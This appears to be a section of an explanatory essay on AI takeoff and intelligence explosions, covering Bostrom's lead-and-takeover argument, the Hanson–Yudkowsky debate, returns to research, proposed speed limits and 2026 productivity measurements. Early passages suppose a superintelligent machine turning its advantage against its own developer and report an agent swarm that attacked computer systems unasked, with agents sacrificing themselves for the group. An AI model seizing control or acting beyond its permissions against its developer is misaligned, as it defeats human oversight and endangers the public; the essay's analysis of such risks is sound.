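All these gaps are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. If the gap in AI is similar, the leader in a fast takeoff would finish before anyone else had started, while in a slow one several projects would go through takeoff at the same time. There are only six cases, however, and all of them needed large physical installations. Bostrom noted that software is easier to steal, and thought globalization and surveillance might shorten the gaps.

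A moderate takeoff could end with one project in control or with several still competing, because a lead can widen during the takeoff. Suppose a takeoff lasts a year, with nine months before the crossover and three after it, and one project is six months ahead. When the leader reaches superintelligence, its rival is still three months short of the crossover. Bostrom thought this lead would be enough for the leader to disable its competitors.

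The growth model shows when a lead widens. Suppose a second project follows the same curve as the first, six months behind. When the leader's intelligence reaches 10, the follower's is 9.5 if n = 1, about 6.1 if n = 0 and 1.7 if n = −1. So n determines both the speed of the takeoff and how much of an advantage a fixed lead gives.

A project with an overwhelming lead might not use it to seize control. Between 1945 and 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and some prominent people, including von Neumann, favoured launching or threatening a first strike against the Soviet Union. In 1946 the government instead proposed international control of nuclear technology, which Stalin rejected. Bostrom thought that people hold back from seizing power partly because they dislike large gambles, cannot predict the outcome and fear that their allies will turn on them next. He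 expected these restraints to be weaker for a superintelligent machine, whose parts need not have separate interests.

The machine might also use its advantage against the project that built it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes a swarm of AI agents that attacked computer systems without being asked to, with some agents sacrificing themselves for the group's success. These agents were far from superintelligent, but their loyalty to one another did not extend to their developer.

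### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson had disputed the idea of a single winner six years before Bostrom's book, in an exchange of blog posts with Yudkowsky. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts; "foom" is slang for very rapid self-improvement.

Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, which makes tools that help improve one another. It keeps the best versions to itself and plans to improve them in private until it can take over most of the world's industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. He argued that no more than three bursts of mutual improvement among tools had ever substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

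Hanson's real example was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools, and the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that a useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

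He also listed conditions that keep competitors close together. For example, they can copy one another when information leaks, and shared standards make the leaked information easier to use. He thought such leaks explain why farming and industry spread among many groups, whereas one early form of life seems to have eliminated all others. Hanson later extended the argument to intelligence in a 2014 post that Brundage quotes. He thought intelligence consists of many good mental modules, so "there's no one place to improve it", and one project could not plausibly improve it vastly faster than the rest of the world.

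Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's list but added recursivity, his term for how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's team had not. Engelbart's team was only weakly self-improving, in the terms of Yudkowsky's 2002 paper, because its tools did not make the researchers more intelligent. Hanson replied that he did not see why AIs should build up a greater advantage from past successes than human teams with good tools.

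Yudkowsky's distinction is real, and it weakens the comparison with Engelbart. But it explains only why AI might improve quickly, and Hanson's point about copying still applies if several projects improve quickly at once. For one project to win, its improvements also have to stay private or come too fast for copying to help. Bostrom gave some reason to expect the second. Rivals who fall too far behind may no longer be able to use the leader's ideas, just as a cyclist who drops too far back loses the shelter of the riders in front.

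At the end of 2026, no one had a lead long enough to be decisive in a slow takeoff. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, believes that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. Lifland (2026) wrote in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* on 1 December that the US lead over China was "nowhere near that long". US companies were also competing with each other. A day later, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, described Anthropic as racing mainly against OpenAI. This fits Hanson's picture of many competitors better than UberTool's plan, but a lead of a few months could still be decisive if progress became fast enough.

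### A speed limit on self-improvement

The possibility of a takeoff now influences legislative proposals. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading AI developer, wrote in the September essay that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a possible law that would include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". He opposed a pause, which he considered infeasible and undesirable.

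Amodei's main speed limit would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. He compared it to the control rod in a nuclear reactor. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic itself will wait 14 days, a period that could grow over time.

In Bostrom's terms, the wait reduces optimization power without changing recalcitrance. It also sets a minimum time between generations, so the intervals could not shrink towards zero as they do when n is negative. But it does not limit how much better each generation can be, and research continues with the previous model during the wait.

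In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. The delay is so short because the AI model already in use is only slightly behind the new one. These figures depend on one takeoff model's assumptions, but they fall far short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei had said could greatly reduce the risk. Häggström thought the 14-day commitment so inadequate that it left him nearly speechless.

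A developer that waits alone also gives up some of its lead, which is one reason to put the limit into law. But a national law would not bind foreign competitors. Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown, resuming only if China appears determined to race regardless.

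## Does each improvement make the next one easier or harder to find?

Good's argument that a machine able to design better machines would lead to an intelligence explosion needs an assumption about returns to research, meaning how much further progress a given increase in research ability yields. Even if every machine built a better one, the gains could shrink so fast that the total improvement would be very small.

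### The proportionality thesis

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) made the missing premise explicit. He distinguished three levels: AI, which is at least as intelligent as an average human; AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human; and AI++, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argued that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++, unless something such as a disaster or a decision to stop prevents this.

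The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people produce the AI. If they use machine learning, they can probably improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Copying a human brain is less promising, because a better copy would not be cleverer than the original.

The step from AI+ to AI++ is Good's argument. If each machine can build one that exceeds it by the same ratio, enough generations will lead to AI++. This assumes that any increase in a designer's intelligence brings a proportional increase in its ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers called this assumption the *proportionality thesis* and considered it the most crucial one in the argument.

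He also described how it might fail. A 10% increase in intelligence might yield only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. If intelligence starts at 100, the next five generations score 110, 115.5, 118.4, 119.9 and 120.6. Intelligence continues to rise with each generation but never reaches 121.4.

Shrinking gains do not always create a ceiling. For example, if each generation's gain is 10% divided by the generation's number (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), intelligence grows without limit, but it takes more than 600 generations to double.

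Chalmers thought diminishing returns were "perhaps the most serious structural obstacle" to an explosion, but he still found the proportionality thesis plausible because small differences in people's design ability seem to make large differences to what they design. For example, Turing helped invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. Chalmers added that even a limited gain in intelligence, combined with a large gain in speed, would have some of the effects of an explosion.

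The philosopher Thorstad (2024) gives a good answer to the Turing example in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. The example comes from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that returns stay high through many rounds of improvement. Thorstad adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much less able to design a machine like Turing's. Chalmers had allowed for this by restating his argument in terms of any ability that helps to increase itself, such as programming. But an explosion in programming ability would matter much less if other abilities, such as doing science, did not rise with it.

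### Objections to sustained growth

Thorstad mainly objects that an intelligence explosion needs growth to keep accelerating over several orders of magnitude, while fast growth often levels off. A 1960 model projected that the world's population would become infinite by 2026. By 2019, the United Nations expected the population to level off at around 11 billion.

One reason growth might slow is that ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States; by the 2000s it led to less than one. In semiconductors, research productivity fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and Moore's law continued only because companies put far more people and money into research. Thorstad argues that machines would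 face the same problem, because the remaining ideas are harder to find no matter who is looking.

The semiconductor figures can also support the other side. Keeping up the pace took about 18 times as much research effort, or just over four doublings. Over the same 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, so each doubling of effort produced about five doublings of transistors. If each doubling of transistors had in turn doubled the research effort, progress would have accelerated. Chips did not do the research, and new ones need factories. But an explosion can occur even while ideas get harder to find, provided research effort grows faster than the difficulty.

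Thorstad's next objection is that a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process. If nine-tenths of a process can speed up but the rest cannot, the whole can become at most ten times faster. This cap is less strict if extra work on some tasks can partly make up for a shortage of work on others. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, derives a formula for it. Even with unlimited computing power, AI can multiply research output by no more than

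(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where α is the share of research tasks that AI can do and σ measures how easily work on one task replaces work on another. When α is 0.9, the limit is tenfold if σ is zero, but about 370-fold if σ is 0.61, Tadepalli's baseline value. The limit also rises as AI learns to do more of the remaining tasks. Bottlenecks are therefore a strong objection only if some essential tasks stay out of the machines' reach for a long time.

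Physical limits will eventually stop growth. Thorstad notes that the transistors in the best circuits are only about ten atoms across and that a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Chalmers, like Yudkowsky, doubted that human intelligence is close to the highest possible. That leaves room for a great deal of growth, but finding ways around a physical limit takes time. This delay matters most for an explosion that needs new chips, and much less for one that comes from better software on existing chips.

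Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources used to improve it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reserves, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance. This pattern partly reflects the choice of scale. In chess, a 400-point rating lead corresponds to odds of about ten to one, so a steady rise in rating means an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Chalmers had noticed that his argument could succeed on one scale of intelligence and fail on another. The relevant scale here is how much useful research a system can do, which chess ratings do not measure.

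### Data and hardware from outside

In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Sebastian Benthall (2017) looks for limits on self-improvement in a single ability, prediction, which nearly every intelligent system needs. The paper considers a program that starts with some assumptions about how likely various hypotheses are and revises them as data come in. By rewriting itself, the program can make its calculations more accurate until they are exact, and faster until it reaches the limit of its hardware. It cannot improve its starting assumptions without evidence, and it has to interact with the world to get better data.

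A program that rewrites itself soon needs new hardware and data to keep improving. If these become more expensive as the program improves, recalcitrance, Bostrom's term for resistance to improvement, also rises. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence eventually grows only linearly.

Benthall does not estimate how far away these limits are. Exact calculation is infeasible for most realistic problems, so better approximations could bring gains for a long time. A machine that designs successors can also try many sets of starting assumptions and keep the ones that learn best. An AI that earns money for its developer helps pay for more chips and data, although that takes longer than rewriting code.

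Data is the harder problem. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites the researcher Beren Millidge's view that "most algorithmic progress is data progress". It adds that AI might help build the practice environments in which later models learn. This is easiest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. In fields that depend on slow experiments, a lack of data could hold progress back for much longer. Benthall presents his argument as a refutation of Bostrom in his subtitle, but he concedes that it is not decisive.

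### Yudkowsky's case for high returns

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) frames the disagreement in terms of "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more thinking ability a system gets by using its present ability to improve itself. Yudkowsky illustrated the idea with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. In a reactor, *k* is the average number of neutrons that each neutron goes on to produce. If *k* is below one, the reaction dies out. The Chicago reactor reached a *k* of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes.

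The reaction was that slow only because a small fraction of the neutrons arrived late. With the same *k* and no delay, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of an intelligence explosion would also depend on how large the returns are and how soon they arrive. An AI that rewrites its software can use the gains almost at once, while one that needs new chip factories has to wait for them to be built.

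Yudkowsky described three possibilities:

- **Fizzle (*k* below one).** Exponentially more effort yields only linear gains, so each round of reinvestment adds less and the AI soon stops improving.
- **Combustion (*k* slightly above one).** AI gradually speeds up the growth of the whole economy, and no single system dominates. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson.
- **Explosion (*k* well above one, with quick returns).** An AI improves its own software or acquires far more hardware, and rapidly leaves people behind.

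Yudkowsky thought an explosion was more likely, mainly because of human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains apparently did not require exponentially more natural selection. As in 2002, he added that people have made all their later inventions without improving their own brains. An AI could improve its equivalent of a brain, so he expected its growth to be much steeper.

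The evidence from evolution counts against a fizzle below the human level. It is much weaker evidence about what happens above that level, and Thorstad's reply to Chalmers applies here too, since high returns over one stretch may not last. Natural selection also works very differently from engineering. Yudkowsky called his short version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified" and wanted researchers to turn such claims into growth curves they could test.

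### Estimating the returns

Researchers have since tried to measure returns in AI software. They mostly study a *software intelligence explosion*, in which progress accelerates without more chips. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, written for the research organization Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns.

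The key quantity is *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling its efficiency doubles the amount of research it can do. If *r* is above one, each doubling of cumulative effort more than doubles efficiency, so growth accelerates. If *r* is below one, growth slows. If *r* is one, growth is exponential, as in the *n* = 0 case of the previous section's growth model.

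The usual method is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli, an economist at the research organization GovAI, compares a new estimate with earlier ones, including those of Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024) and of Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025). Davidson and Houlden (2025) made another in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*

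| Estimate | Main evidence | Central value of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Efficiency gains in several fields | none given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

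Most of these ranges include values above and below one, so they are consistent with both acceleration and slowdown. Tadepalli's estimate shows why the ranges are so wide. It assumes that AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year while research staff grow about 2.4-fold. But the evidence on efficiency varies widely. Prices for running openly available models suggest gains of 3.2-fold a year, which would make *r* about 1.4. Another study counted only improvements that work equally well at any scale and found gains of about 9% a year, which would make *r* about 0.1.

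Tadepalli adds a second condition. Efficiency supplies more automated researchers, but AI also has to take over new kinds of work, or the tasks left to people will slow progress. To estimate the pace of automation, Tadepalli uses data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, on how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that AI can complete. If long tasks are distributed as Tadepalli's model assumes, each doubling of that length automates about 60% of the work still left to people. This condition looks easier to meet, with estimated returns of 3.45 against the required 1, although the range runs from 0.60 to 8.22.

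Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges chosen to span the published evidence. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments.

An explosion could also be small. Davidson and Houlden model its size using factors including the returns to research, the initial speed-up from automation and the distance to the limits of software. They guess there is about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress at the recent pace into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit more than ten years' worth into the same period.

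### Could experiments hold AI back?

More automated researchers may not help much if they have to wait for computers to test their ideas. Economists use the *elasticity of substitution* between labour and computing power to measure how easily one can replace the other. If it is above one, extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments, but if it is below one, the shortage eventually limits progress however many researchers there are.

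Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, and they examined how much the companies increased computing power per employee in response. Their estimate was 2.58, which suggests that researchers can easily replace computing power.

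Whitfill and Wu then accounted for experiments getting bigger as the leading models do. Their estimate fell to −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which suggests that researchers cannot replace experiments at all. If so, a software explosion would require ideas to become easier to find as software improves, which they consider fairly implausible.

The data cannot settle which version is right, because there are only 27 observations and the authors had to assume that research always used a third as much computing power as training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. A different ratio would not affect the results if it stayed constant, but if it changed over the years, both results could be wrong.

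Eth and Davidson accept that costly experiments and months-long training runs are obstacles. They reply that better algorithms have historically made both more efficient, so AI could keep speeding them up. Their argument works only if the better algorithms do not need larger computers. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many past improvements helped mainly at large scale. If that pattern continues, progress with a fixed stock of chips would eventually stall. But the pattern may exist only because companies were looking for improvements that suited their growing computing power.

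Cunningham and colleagues also tried to estimate whether AI progress could already sustain its own acceleration without more staff or computing power. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI. By their calculation, self-sustaining acceleration would require each additional point on the index to raise research productivity by at least 15%.

The best figure the authors could find was about 9% a point. It comes from a fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported from using Claude, over a period in which Claude gained 16 points. The authors think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. A gain of 15% a point would have compounded to more than ninefold. But 9% is an average, and the authors believe the figure has been rising, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

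### The measurements of 2026

Other data from AI companies suggest that the feedback is getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues cite *When AI builds itself* (2026), by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, which reports that the lines of code each engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. It also compares Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models released in 2025.

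Another Anthropic study, by Favaro and Phillie Wright, tried to measure automation itself. As Tadepalli describes the method, they divided the company's work on developing models into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. They published only overall shares, so outsiders cannot see which tasks AI has taken over. These shares also don't measure how much faster research goes. For example, if AI takes over a quarter of the work, but every task is essential and people still do the rest at the old speed, research can become at most about 1.33 times as fast.

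In a survey that METR published in May 2026, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, well below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported. These self-reports are unreliable, and Cunningham and colleagues find the size of the reported gains hard to interpret. But they consider the upward trend clear, because an influential study from early 2025 had found that AI made programmers less productive.

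Tests of models' research ability give mixed results. In reports that Anthropic and OpenAI published with their models in 2026, the models generally did better on optimization problems than people given 8 to 40 hours, but they solved few of the complex debugging problems. Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra (2026) examined four attempts at autonomous research and found weaknesses in the models' research judgement and in how they carried out the work. Benchmark problems also differ from those that arise in training a real model.

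If AI is good at only some parts of the work, the result could be a short spurt of growth instead of an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency. AI can at most double that efficiency, and further progress then depends on parts of the work where AI may help much less.

A clear acceleration in AI progress could come from self-improvement, from added money, staff and chips, or from both. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the leading companies' staff grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. The computing power used to train models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, which would bring progress even if AI contributed nothing to research. They also report OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its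 research computing devoted to running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. That growth shows how useful the company finds its models, but it also means that far more resources are going into research.

A company could separate the two causes by giving similar teams the same staff and computing power but models of different ability, then comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues call for a randomized trial of the productivity gains from more capable models. They also want companies to publish how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI, because they found almost no public data on spending for running AI.
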